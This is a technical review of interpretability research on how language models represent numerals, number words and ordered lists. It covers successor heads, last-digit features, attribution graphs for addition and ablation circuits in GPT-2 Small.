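Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, compared numerals with number words for the numbers 1 to 9. They wrote five sentences for each of several tasks, such as counting objects ("I have a total of 3 apples"), comparing, adding, multiplying, naming an odd or a prime number, and giving the number before or after another. Every number appeared both as a numeral and as an English word. They ran the sentences through four models and saved the activation at the number, mostly from three quarters of the way through the layers. Two of the models, GPT-2 and BERT (which fills in missing words using the text on both sides), were small and old. The others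 were Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on mathematics.

### Separate regions, similar order

In two-dimensional plots of the activations, numerals and number words occupied different regions, and the numbers were in order within each region. A plot for Qwen2.5-Math that also included Wikipedia text showed two nearly parallel layouts. Hu and colleagues conclude that the relations between numbers are the same in both formats, but each number's location depends on its format.

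Numerals and number words can occupy separate regions and still share a code for number, since the residual stream has to carry the format as well as the number. Later layers just need to be able to separate the two. If the step from "3" to "three" is the same vector as the step from "8" to "eight", a later layer can ignore that direction and read the same number from both formats. In that case, we'd expect numerals and number words to have parallel layouts. But a plot reduces hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two, and t-SNE, one of the methods used here, keeps close neighbours together by distorting larger distances, so the relative position of two clusters means little.

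The paper also contains precise figures, which are easy to mistake for comparisons between formats. Most of them compare tasks.

| Measure | Result | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes disparity | 0.010 on average (0.077–0.273 when shuffled) | Tasks, numerals only |
| Subspace overlap | Mostly below 0.2 | Tasks, numerals only |
| Canonical correlation | Mostly 0.80–0.90 | Tasks, numerals only |
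| Two-dimensional plots | Separate regions, similar order | Numerals and words |
| Sparseness | 0.137 for numerals, 0.156 for words | Numerals and words |

Procrustes analysis takes two sets of nine points, X and Y, and shifts, rotates and rescales one so that it lies as closely as possible over the other. The disparity is the mismatch that remains:

M² = min ‖sXR + t − Y‖²

where s is the scaling, R the rotation and t the shift. Subspace overlap is the share of one task's variation that lies along the main directions of another's. It was low for most pairs of tasks, and highest (0.36–0.42) between giving the next number and giving the previous one. Canonical correlation is more lenient, because it can stretch and mix the directions of both tasks to make them agree. The numerals therefore varied along different directions in different tasks, but a linear map could convert much of one arrangement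 into another. Sparseness, the one figure that does compare formats, measures how widely activity is spread across dimensions. Two formats could have equal sparseness and completely unrelated arrangements.

The low disparity between tasks is partly expected, because the numeral "3" puts the same embedding into the residual stream whatever the task, and the layers only add to it. The arrangements therefore have something in common from the start. A low disparity between formats would be more informative, since "3" and "three" begin with different embeddings, but Hu and colleagues don't report one.

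Nine points are also easy to align. In a space with eight or more dimensions, nine points can all be the same distance apart, as three points can in a plane. In thousands of dimensions, unrelated vectors of similar length are nearly the same distance apart. Any two such sets fit over each other almost perfectly, no matter which points are matched. A model that gave every number an arbitrary vector could therefore produce a disparity near zero.

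As a baseline, Hu and colleagues reassigned the numbers to the points at random and aligned them again, which raised the disparity at least sevenfold. Shuffling equally spaced points would have changed nothing, so the arrangement does depend on which number is which. However, any two lists in which neighbours lie close together, presumably including 1 to 9 and January to September, would align better than shuffled ones, so the baseline can't show that the common arrangement has anything to do with amounts. The paper reports no baseline for the canonical correlations, and with only a few dozen sentences per task and many directions to adjust, the method can find high correlations in unrelated data.

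In another plot, for Qwen2.5-Math, odd and even numbers fell into separate groups along the same direction, whether they were written as numerals or words. But a typical sentence for this task was "The set of odd numbers includes three", so the model had processed the word "odd" before it reached the number.

### Neurons that respond to both formats

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, directly compared how single neurons respond to numerals and number words in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They looked for MLP neurons with a preferred number, such as a neuron that responds most to 17 and less to numbers farther away. They then measured whether each neuron's response curve kept its shape when the numbers were written as words, such as "seventeen" instead of "17".

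In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the correlation between the two curves was 0.59 to 0.70. For random neurons in the same models it was 0.30 to 0.51, perhaps because any response that changes gradually with a number's size will do so in both formats. The margin over random neurons was large in Phi but modest in Ministral-8B. So these neurons respond to the number itself to some degree, but their responses to "seventeen" and "17" still differ considerably.

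The Qwen3 models scored lower, from 0.55 in the smallest to 0.01 in the 14-billion-parameter model. A model of that size probably can connect "17" with "seventeen", but through other neurons or through directions spread over many neurons, which this test would miss.

### The triple-code model

Hu and colleagues draw on the triple-code model, a theory of how people process numbers that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposed in 1992. It holds that people represent numbers in three connected codes. According to *The role of the intraparietal sulcus in numeracy*, a visual code for digits supports reading and writing numerals and multi-digit calculation. A verbal code for number words supports counting and the recall of facts such as multiplication tables. An approximate magnitude code supports estimation and comparison.

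*Arithmetic Memory Is Modality Specific* explains that the model also allows a direct path between digits and words that bypasses magnitude. Consistent with this, adults in an experiment in *Adults' Arithmetic Builds on Fast and Automatic Processing of Arabic Digits* matched spoken number words with digits without showing a distance effect. This effect appears when people compare amounts, where they are slower with close numbers such as 8 and 9 than with distant ones such as 1 and 9. Its absence from the matching task suggests that people can connect "nine" with 9 without considering how much nine is.

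Michael McCloskey and colleagues developed an older rival model that is closer to the shared number code. *Empirical and Theoretical Studies on Number Comparison* describes it as having one module that converts every format into a common abstract form, another that calculates with that form, and a third that turns the result into speech or writing.

The triple-code model assigns counting to the verbal code, even though people also have a magnitude code, which they use for other tasks. A language model could likewise represent amounts well and still get from "nine" to "ten" through a memorised sequence of words. None of this is evidence about transformers, but the combination is worth looking for in them.

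### Numerals as strings of digits

A numeral is also a piece of text, and this affects how models treat it. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two distance measures. One depends on the difference between the numbers' logarithms. The other, edit distance, is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one numeral into the other, so 785 and 685 are one edit apart.

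On average, logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. Writing the numbers as int(785) or str(785), programming notation for an integer and a piece of text, changed the relative influence of the two distances but eliminated neither. Edit distance alone explained 16% with int() and 31% with str().

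These models encode each numeral in this range as a single token, so they must have learned how the tokens are spelled. The same is true of the Llama 3 model that Levy and Geva probed for separate digits.

A numeral's spelling can lead a model to a wrong answer. Marjieh and colleagues described a chemist who needs a concentration of 785 parts per million and has test tubes containing 685 and 791, then asked models which concentration was more similar to the one needed. Llama-3.1-8B chose the tube that shared more digits with the target on 37% of three-digit questions like this one and 47% of five-digit questions. GPT-4o made this mistake on fewer than 1% of questions of either length.

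The way numbers are written complicates comparisons between numerals and words. "Nine" and "five" share the letters "i" and "e", but "9" and "5" have no characters in common. For larger numbers, the two forms share a decimal structure. "Seven hundred eighty-five" and "six hundred eighty-five" differ by one word, just as "785" and "685" differ by one digit. If a model's states for large numerals and large number words are arranged similarly, part of the similarity may come from this shared structure rather than from the amounts.

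### English words in the middle layers

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that language models represent different kinds of input in a shared space in their middle layers. They expect English words to be the most useful for interpreting that space in a model trained mostly on English. One of their tests used arithmetic.

They first compared the activations for expressions such as "5+3" and "five plus three". These were similar, but the researchers point out that numerals and their words already have similar embeddings, so even a method that ignored word order would find this. The activations for "5+3" were also closer to those for "two plus six" than to those for expressions with a different value, which could mean that the model had computed eight in both cases. However, the comparison pairs included expressions with much larger numbers, so the similarity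 might reflect only the rough size of the numbers.

The next test used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output layer to an intermediate state to score possible next tokens. Given a prompt such as "8=5+", Llama-3 should continue with "3". The scores for "3" and "three" were similar until about layer 25, after which "3" scored higher. This result is weaker than the one for Chinese text, where the English translation of the next word scored well above the Chinese word from layer 17 to layer 31. Similar scores could also mean that both were low. A PCA plot adds some support, since the states passed through the region of the English number words before reaching the numerals.

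These tests use the model's state before the number appears, because the state at "three" usually represents what comes after that word. Hu and colleagues took their activations from the number token itself, in fairly late layers, so some of the separation between formats in GPT-2 and the Qwen models may reflect different predictions about the next word.

Wu, Yu and colleagues also tested whether states from English text could control which numerals a model writes. Given "4=1+", a model would normally write "3". They took one state from English text where the next word was "three" and another where it was "two", then added the difference between them at the plus sign. When the added difference was large enough, the models wrote the smaller number and then added another term to make the sum correct, as in "4=1+2+1", in more than 90% of cases.

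This is good evidence that numerals and number words share something the model uses. But the researchers made the change close to the output, at layer 25 in Llama-3 and layer 30 in Llama-2. If the output directions for "2" and "two" are similar, the added vector could have raised the score of "2" directly. The model could then have produced the "+1" by reading "4=1+2" in its own output and completing the sum, so the "+1" isn't evidence of a deeper change. The experiment therefore supports a shared representation of the number about to be written more strongly than a shared representation used for the calculation.

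### Accuracy with words, fractions and units

If a model converts every number format into the same code, the format used in a question shouldn't affect the answer. For small numbers, it has little effect. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) wrote 1,000 word problems containing a multiplier from 2 to 12 and gave each to five open systems twice, once with the multiplier as a numeral and once as a word. No system's accuracy changed by more than three problems in 1,000.

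Accuracy was close to 100% with both numerals and number words, but all the test problems came from one template. A model would pass this test whether it used a shared code for both formats or a dozen stored links from words to numerals.

Other changes of format caused more errors. Writing decimals as fractions lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points in four of the five systems. Restating quantities in smaller units, such as 200 centimetres for 2 metres, reduced Mistral Small 4's accuracy from 98% to 70%, and 265 of its answers were wrong by an exact power of ten. The open models that Yuchi and colleagues tested averaged 57% when the two numbers were in different notations, but made no mistakes when both were in the same notation. Further training on mixed pairs raised the average to 92%.

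Models sometimes handle number words better than numerals. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector for use in search. The models had to match a question such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with an answer containing 20% rather than 5%. The models averaged 54%, barely above chance, and most did slightly better when the numbers were written as words.

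### Reading, computing and writing

When a model fails in an unfamiliar format, the error could have occurred at any of several stages. Suppose it gets 7 + 8 wrong when the sum is written as ७ + ८ in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. It may have failed to recognise the digits, added them incorrectly, or reached fifteen but been unable to write १५.

Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, provide some evidence for separating these stages. They tested four large models from 2024 and 2025 on numbers in 20 scripts. When asked only to translate a number into ordinary numerals, the models averaged 77–92% accuracy. Changing the script lowered their accuracy on arithmetic by roughly 66–87%. The models could read many numbers that they couldn't calculate with, although translating a number on request is easier than doing so silently during a calculation.

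Naming the script in the prompt didn't help. A list showing which digit corresponds to which helped most. Because the list contains no information about how to add, the models' ability to calculate was probably not the main obstacle. The list could have helped the models read the digits, write them, or both. Translating the word for the operation, such as "plus", into a language that uses the script also improved accuracy considerably, even though the digits stayed the same, so part of the difficulty seems to have come from mixing scripts.

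Reddy and colleagues isolated the writing of numbers more clearly by testing punctuation. They used ordinary digits with conventions such as 922.436,38, where a point separates the thousands and a comma precedes the decimals. Most models did fairly well when any answer format was acceptable. They were less accurate when the answer had to be in the same format as the question, and adding two worked examples raised accuracy by 20–60%. The input and the sum were the same in each case, so much of the failure came from producing the required format.

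Marking can also introduce errors. In Atta-Duncan's test, accuracy appeared to collapse on questions in scientific notation, mostly because the marking program didn't accept answers such as 8.23 × 10³. With this corrected, the two versions of Qwen3.5-9B still lost 10–11 points, but Mistral Small 4 lost none.

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model uses the same mechanisms to calculate in different formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, corrected most of the wrong answers that Llama-3 models gave in one format by copying in neuron activations from a correct answer in another. This suggests that in those cases the error arose before the final stages of the calculation.

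## Features shared by "three", "3" and "March"

If a model has one "next" operation for every format, some component should turn "three" into "four", "3" into "4" and "March" into "April". Gould and colleagues searched for such a component among attention heads and found several that nearly do this. They then decomposed the states those heads read and found features shared by number words, numerals and months.

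### How to recognise a successor head

The search needed lists with a fixed order, made of items that are single tokens. There were eight:

| List | Items |
|---|---|
| Numerals | 1 to 200 |
| Number words | "one" to "twenty" |
| Ordinal words | "first" to "tenth" |
| Days | "Monday" to "Sunday" |
| Day abbreviations | "Mon" to "Sun" |
| Months | "January" to "December" |
| Month abbreviations | "Jan" to "Dec" |
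| Letters | "A" to "Z" |

Most items have several versions, such as one with a leading space and one without, which brings the total to 1,041 tokens. Days and months wrap around, so "Monday" is the successor of "Sunday". "Twenty" and "Z" have no successor.

For every token t, one can calculate what a head would write if it attended to t alone. Elhage and colleagues did this by multiplying the token's embedding by the head's output-value matrix W and then by the unembedding matrix U. Gould and colleagues pass the embedding through the first MLP layer before the head reads it. If m(t) is that layer's output, then

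scores(t) = m(t) · W · U

gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. They call this the effective OV circuit, where OV stands for output-value. A head passes the test on "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher score than any other day. The head's successor score is the share of tokens on which it passes, and a successor head is one that passes on more than half.

The successor score, however, compares "Tuesday" only with the other days, not with "Wed", "3" or "morning". A head could therefore have a perfect score even if another component determines the format.

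Successor heads appear in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, although GPT-2 Large has none. Head 9.1 is the usual example in GPT-2 Small. The detailed work is on head 0 of layer 12 in Pythia-1.4B, which has a successor score eight times that of the model's next-best head.

The first MLP layer does not compute the next item in a sequence by itself. Gould and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B prompts that called for the next item in a list, then applied the tuned lens to the state after that layer. The lens predicted the successor less than 1% of the time. It often predicted "time" after "first" and "morning" after "Sunday". These are ordinary bigrams, of the kind that Chang and Bergen traced largely to the same layer. In these two models, then, the most common stored pairs appear almost immediately, before the successor does.

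These results don't rule out simple association. The head's matrix could hold one link from "three" to "four" and an unrelated link from "3" to "4", and its successor score would be just as high. Ruling out association requires evidence that the head reads something "three" and "3" have in common.

### Splitting a token into position and list

Gould and colleagues propose that m(t) is the sum of a position vector and a list vector. If so, adding the position vector from "3" to the list vector from "January" should give a state that works like the state for "March".

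To test this, they trained two matrices, P and L, to extract the two parts. The matrices had to add up to the identity matrix, so that the two parts of any token always sum to the original state. The spliced state in this example is

m("3") · P + m("January") · L

and training pushed it towards the real state for "March" in three ways. The distance between the two had to be small, the spliced state had to decode to "March", and the successor head had to respond to both in the same way.

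Unembedding m("March") directly predicts the word after "March", so the researchers trained another matrix to recover the token itself. This matrix correctly recovered 97.4% of 1,000 tokens that were not used to train it.

With this decoder, the spliced states gave the right token for all 500 held-out pairs. This result is weaker than it looks, because the matrices had been trained on the same tokens in other pairs. If "3" and "January" were a held-out pair, for example, the training pairs still included each of them with other partners. The states in Pythia-1.4B also have 2,048 dimensions, about twice the number of tokens in the lists, so the matrices could probably memorize each token's position and list.

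Roman numerals are a much better test because none appeared in training. Combining VI with "one" gave "six", and combining it with "January" gave "June". The method worked for every Roman numeral from I to XII except I, V and X, which are also letters. For example, combining I, the ninth letter of the alphabet, with "one" gave "nine".

V is the 22nd letter, and combining it with "1" gave "22", but combining it with "one" gave "twenty", the last number word on the list. The lists of ordinal words, days and months have no 22nd item either, and there V gave "second", "Tuesday" and "February". Their positions match the last digit of 22, which suggests that the state carries the last digit separately from the rest of the number.

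Gould and colleagues also mention that, in informal tests, the position part of "triangle" decodes to 3 and that of "week" to 7. A triangle isn't third in any list, so the position part may also encode how many of something there are. Two hand-picked words are too few to establish this, but they would be a good starting point for a larger test.

The results were much worse when the researchers passed the spliced states through the successor head. The head gave the right next item for 90% of held-out pairs, but for only 12.5% of the combinations with Roman numerals. Despite the low score, the head could still use the spliced position. When the list part came from "one", it produced the right next number for all nine unambiguous Roman numerals, but never in the right format, a number word. II gave "Third" instead of "three", VII gave "eighth" and XI gave "12".

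With days and months, the output was often an unrelated fragment such as "RS" or "CS". Gould and colleagues suspect that P captures some information about the list as well as the position, and that this extra information affects the head but not the decoder.

### Features for the last digit

To find out what the position part consists of, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, describe the method as rewriting an activation x in the form

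x = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + error

Each vᵢ is a feature, a fixed direction of length one. The coefficient fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant vector. Training minimises the error plus a penalty on the coefficients, and the penalty drives most of them to zero. Some error always remains. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained, it accounted for 1–15% of the variance.

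Gould and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 512 features on m(t), using the numerals from 0 to 500 and the other lists. For each numeral, they removed one feature at a time and checked which removal most reduced the successor head's probability for the next numeral. Numerals with the same last digit tended to depend on the same feature. In each group of ten, such as 3, 13, 23 to 93, an average of 58.5% of the numerals had the same most important feature.

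Averaging these choices over 100 training runs gave ten features, called mod-10 features, one for each last digit (f₀ to f₉). When the head receives only f₃, it raises the scores of 4, 14, 24 and other numerals ending in 4. The same pattern appeared in Pythia-2.8B and in a medium-sized GPT-2 model.

An autoencoder can produce tidy features that reflect its own training more than the model, so the paper checks them in two other ways. One is a linear probe, trained on numerals to predict the last digit. The direction it learned for each digit was similar to the corresponding feature, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71 (1 would mean identical directions). The paper then tested the probe on 102 non-numeral tokens, including number words, ordinal words, months, days and Roman numerals. The probe classified 94 correctly and failed on January, December, Friday, Saturday, Sunday, V, X and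 XV.

For most of those tokens, the last digit is the same as the position, so a correct answer for "three" or "March" doesn't show which of the two the probe detects. The last digit and the position differ for the words from "eleven" to "nineteen", and the probe got all of them right. It put "twelve" with 2 and 32, as it should if the code is for the last digit.

The researchers repeated the exercise with remainders for every divisor from 2 to 25, and the probe for 10 carried over best from numerals to other tokens. The probe for 7 got no days of the week right, and the probe for 12 got only eight months right. Days and months therefore seem to fit, imperfectly, into the decimal pattern of numerals. This is consistent with the circle of months that Karkada and colleagues explained, because a probe trained on numerals could not find a cycle that only months follow.

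The other check uses no trained tools. Gould and colleagues ablated each neuron in the first MLP layer in turn and recorded the effect on the head's probability for the next numeral. Many of the 16 neurons with the largest effect fired in a repeating pattern as the numerals went up, and the most common period was 10.

### Turning "fifth" into "seventh"

If the ten features carry the last digit and the rest of the state carries the list, then swapping one feature for another should change the number and leave the format alone. The paper works this through with "fifth":

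1. Take the state m("fifth").
2. Measure how much of f₅ it contains, k = m("fifth") · f₅.
3. Remove that amount and put in the same amount of f₇, which gives m("fifth") − k f₅ + k f₇.
4. Apply the successor head and the unembedding matrix.

The edited state should now behave like "seventh", so the highest-scoring ordinal word should be "eighth", and it is. Since f₅ and f₇ came from numerals, this is the best single piece of evidence that numerals and ordinal words share something the head uses.

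The same method worked for 89% of upward edits (those where the new last digit is larger than the old one) to the numerals from 20 to 29. For months it worked 53% of the time, and only with k doubled. The published tables for number words show success in roughly two thirds of upward edits within the range "zero" to "nine" and nine tenths of those within "ten" to "nineteen". As with the successor score, the right answer only had to score higher than other items on the same list.

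Downward edits mostly failed. The head is biased towards later items. Given "fifth", it scores most of the ordinal words after "fifth" above the ones before it. This bias is absent when the head reads the ten features alone, so some other part of the state must cause it. In the twenties, two thirds of the downward edits produced a number ten too high but with the right last digit, as expected if the edit controls the last digit while the unedited part of the state still rules out smaller numbers.

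The recipe didn't work for days or letters. It worked oddly for months, with f₁ behaving like November, the eleventh month, instead of January. The evidence for shared features is therefore good for numerals, number words and ordinal words, mixed for months, and poor for days and letters.

### From last digits to numbers

"2", "twelve", "32" and "February" have little in common except a last digit, so a feature they share can't be a code for magnitude. The state contains more than the last digit, since V decoded to "22" and the head favours later items. Gould and colleagues did not find the features responsible for this. Bassi and Tomar used autoencoders on other models and found no features that rose steadily with magnitude.

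Being able to read a number's last digit from a model's activations also doesn't show that the model has computed anything with it. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.2-1B with extra training on arithmetic. Just before the model answered an addition problem, a linear probe recovered the last digits of the two addends with 87% and 98% accuracy. It recovered the last digit of their sum with 12.7% accuracy, barely above the 10% expected by chance. The successor head is stronger evidence of computation, because its output is the next item.

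But that output comes from one short path through the model. In a real run, the head in layer 12 reads a residual stream that every earlier layer has added to, while the effective OV circuit includes only the first MLP layer. Using this circuit also means assuming that the head attends to the right token. The successor score measures a property of the model's weights, and finding out whether the model counts this way when given "seven eight nine" takes a separate experiment.

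Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, selected possible successor heads in three models by how strongly they attended to the current token, then replaced the outputs of the top five with averages. In OLMoE, a model with about a billion active parameters, this lowered accuracy on sequences of numerals, ordinal words, days and months by only 1.7 percentage points. Doing the same to a group of heads that attend to the previous token lowered it by 57.6 points. Xu did not calculate successor scores, so the five heads may not be successor heads in the original sense. The result mainly shows that attention patterns are a poor way to find the components that do the counting.

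A model can also have both common features and stored links. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found features that promote the next item for both numbers and letters, along with a feature specific to "3" and "4".

The number words in the lists stop at "twenty", so these experiments don't cover words that a model has to assemble from several tokens.

### Transcoders and the addition of 36 and 59

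A sparse autoencoder describes a state at one point in the network. A transcoder describes what an MLP layer does: it reads the layer's input and tries to reproduce the layer's output using a small number of active features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

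aˡ = φ(Eˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ Dᵏˡ aᵏ, summed over layers k up to and including l

Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, Eˡ is a matrix that reads features from it, and φ sets any value below a threshold to zero. Dᵏˡ is the matrix through which features from layer k write to layer l, and ŷˡ is the estimate of layer l's MLP output.

The researchers replace the MLP layers with these features to get a stand-in for the model that is easier to read. Then, for one prompt at a time, they hold the attention patterns fixed and add an error term wherever the stand-in differs from the model. This makes the influence of one feature on another equal to the first feature's activation times a fixed weight. An attribution graph maps these influences from the prompt to the output.

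For "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku has two main routes, one for the last digit and one for the approximate sum. In the first, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that combination, which promotes sums ending in 5. The second combines "about 36" and "about 60" into "about 92". A sum near 92 and a last digit of 5 give 95.

The combination feature works like an entry in an addition table, for a mathematical reason. Before the threshold, a feature's activation is the sum of one contribution from each addend. Suppose a single feature responded to every pair that makes five, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, those two pairs have the same four contributions as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two sums are positive, at least one of the second two must be positive as well, so the feature would also respond to a pair that makes four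 or six. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, which table entries provide. This problem does not arise for "next", because counting has only one number as input, and a single linear step can take f₃ to numerals ending in 4.

Ameisen and colleagues checked the graph by reversing the sign of groups of features in the actual model. Reversing "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, which keeps the tens digit and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, although 6 + 6 would predict 92. So the two routes are separate, but the edits don't control the answer exactly.

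The model also uses its addition-table entries outside written sums. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the feature for 6 + 9 is also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes starts at minute 6, and in citations of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction for the year changed from 1995 to 1998.

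This is a stored table, but it is far from simple association between tokens, because the model uses the same entry for texts that share almost no wording. The edits were made while the model was running, so they are better evidence that it uses the table than the successor score is. However, Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose the published examples from the successes.

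### Parity and order in GPT-2 Small

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, applied the same method to a much smaller model, GPT-2 Small. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small and prompted the model with "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Any two-digit number above 11 is a sensible continuation. Earlier work had traced the model's ability to choose such a number to a group of MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

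Some of the features looked right for the task, while others recorded properties of numerals that the task doesn't require. One responded mainly to starting years ending in 1 and promoted numbers ending in 2. In ordinary text it was active just before a 2 in numbered lists and dates, so its role resembles that of f₁ for the successor head. Another promoted multiples of five.

The most surprising feature, a parity feature, promoted even numbers when the starting year was odd. In ordinary text, it was most active before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as after "and" in "pros and cons". Goodfire interpret it as a general feature for opposites. If they are right, someone who plotted only its effect on numerals would have taken it for an "even number" feature and missed most of what it does.

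The text examples for a feature often did not match its measured effects. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" was most active before later years in passages full of dates, including one date in Roman numerals. But in the task, it promoted years above 60 regardless of the starting year, so it would have promoted 1762 even after 1790. Goodfire selected all the features with a single prompt, and using more prompts might have removed some of the puzzling features.

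### Number words and the reliability of features

Neither the work on addition nor the Goodfire replication tested number words. The sums in the prompts, the published examples of reuse and the starting years were all written in digits, except for a date in Roman numerals in one passage from a list of examples. We don't know whether the 6 + 9 feature responds to "thirty-six plus fifty-nine".

Lindsey and colleagues ran this kind of test across languages, asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt, the model wrote the opposite of "hot" in each language. A similar swap between "nine" and "9" would show whether the number features are as independent of format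 as these features are of language.

Anyone who finds a feature for nine in this way will have to show that it belongs to the model and isn't just a product of one transcoder's training run. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that many features match a single MLP neuron. When the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, those features tended to reappear. The other features varied more between runs and matched the layer's computation less well. A "nine" feature from one transcoder might therefore be missing from the next. The last-digit features are less likely than most to have this problem, because they are averages over 100 runs and neurons show the same period.

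Feature labels also need checking. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an automated system that names and groups the features in a graph. On addition problems, only 12 of its 1,885 groups were named after an arithmetic mechanism. Most names referred to particular digits or to writing a number, although the groups scored well on standard tests of interpretability. Ameisen and colleagues could see the addition table because they plotted each feature's activity for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. A similar plot for counting would show each feature's activity for every number in every format, which would distinguish a feature for nine from one for the token "9" or for numerals in general.

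## Removing heads and layers

A successor score describes one head in isolation. To test whether a model needs that head to count, researchers remove it from the running model and see how the answer changes, a method called ablation. In the most direct test for shared machinery, Lan and colleagues used ablation to search for the heads and MLP layers that GPT-2 Small needs to continue sequences of numerals, number words and months, then compared the three sets.

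### Choosing a replacement

Removing a head means replacing its output with something else, because later layers still need an input. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros. This also deletes any constant part of the output that later layers depend on, so it can cause damage unrelated to the task. Mean ablation replaces the output with the head's average output over a set of other prompts. The average keeps what those prompts have in common and blurs what differs between them, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment removes.

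*One is 1* (L, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a hackathon project and early version of the same investigation, describes how this can go wrong. The team tested GPT-2 Small on numerals from 1 to 10 and took the replacement averages from numerals from 11 to 20. That removed the particular numbers, but every sequence behind the averages still went up by one, so the replacement kept some of the information they wanted to remove, as they acknowledge.

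Lan and colleagues took their averages from scrambled lists instead. "1 2 3" might become "8 1 4", while the words around the numbers stayed the same. They also never let the last two items be consecutive, since those two alone can be enough for the model to continue the list. The average still indicates that a numeral is present, but not which one or that the list is in order.

### The counting circuits in GPT-2 Small

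Each prompt places the list among other words, as in "Anne born in 2. Chelsea born in 3." and so on, and ends just before the next number. The prompts for the other two lists are the same except that "2" becomes "two" or "February". All items are between 1 and 12. Each list had 1,536 prompts, and the researchers kept only templates for which the model already gave the right answer at least twice the probability of the wrong one.

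The wrong answer here is the last item shown. If the list ends in "5", the performance score is

score = [logit("6") − logit("5")] after ablation ÷ [logit("6") − logit("5")] before ablation

A score of 100% means that the ablation did not change the correct next number's lead over the last number in the sequence, and a negative score means that the model now rates the last number higher. The score depends only on these two tokens. If the ablation made "years" the top prediction but left "six" just as far ahead of "five", the score would still be 100%.

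To find the components that matter, the researchers pruned the model step by step:

1. Start with all 144 heads and 12 MLP layers.
2. Go from the last layer to the first, replacing one component at a time with its average over the scrambled lists.
3. Leave the component out if the score stays above 80%, and otherwise put it back.
4. Repeat the sweep from the first layer to the last, and continue in alternating directions until a sweep removes nothing.

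The remaining components form a circuit. According to the published head lists, the numeral circuit has 14 heads, the number-word circuit has 19 and the month circuit has 13. Eight heads are in all three. Thirteen of the 14 numeral heads are also in the number-word circuit, whereas two random sets of these sizes would share about two.

The result depends partly on the order of removal. If two heads can do the same job, the sweep removes whichever one it reaches first and then has to keep the other. Lan and colleagues found several circuits that worked about equally well for the same list, though the most important heads appeared in most of them.

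They propose that these heads have different roles. In their notation, head 1.5 is head 5 in layer 1, with layers counted from 0.

- **Head 1.5** connects items of the same kind, attending from numerals to earlier numerals and from months to earlier months.
- **Head 4.4** does the same only when the items are in order. In a prompt with ordered months and scrambled numerals, it connected the months but not the numerals.
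- **Head 7.11** attends from the end of the prompt to the list items, mostly the recent ones, and may bring information about the sequence to the place where the model makes its prediction.
- **Head 9.1** attends almost entirely to the most recent item. It is also a successor head.
- **MLP 9** does most of the work of finding the next item. This part of the proposal relies on logit-lens readings, in which the right answer usually first appears after this layer. Head 9.1 may only strengthen the answer or act as a backup.

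The head descriptions come mainly from attention patterns, which show which tokens a head attends to but not what it outputs. These patterns can also be misleading about how much a head matters. Removing head 4.4 from the whole model lowered the score by 13% on numerals and 52% on number words, although Lan and colleagues took its weaker attention among number words than among numerals as a sign that it is more important for numerals.

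Whether a head helps or hurts can depend on the comparison. L and colleagues gave the model lists with a repeated last item, such as "1 2 3 3", and restored one head's normal output at a time. Restoring head 9.1 helped the most for numerals, number words, months and days. Restoring head 7.11 or 4.4 slightly worsened the result for numerals, although both count as important under ablation. Two differences from the ablation experiments could explain this: a repeated last item leaves much of the order intact, and these lists had no names between the items.

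### Running one list on another list's circuit

If numerals and number words share components, a circuit found with one should work for the other. Lan and colleagues tested this by keeping one circuit at a time and replacing everything else. One of the circuits was for an unrelated task, indirect object identification, in which a model has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

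| Circuit kept | Score on numerals | Score on number words | Score on months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Indirect objects | −7% | −16% | −9% |

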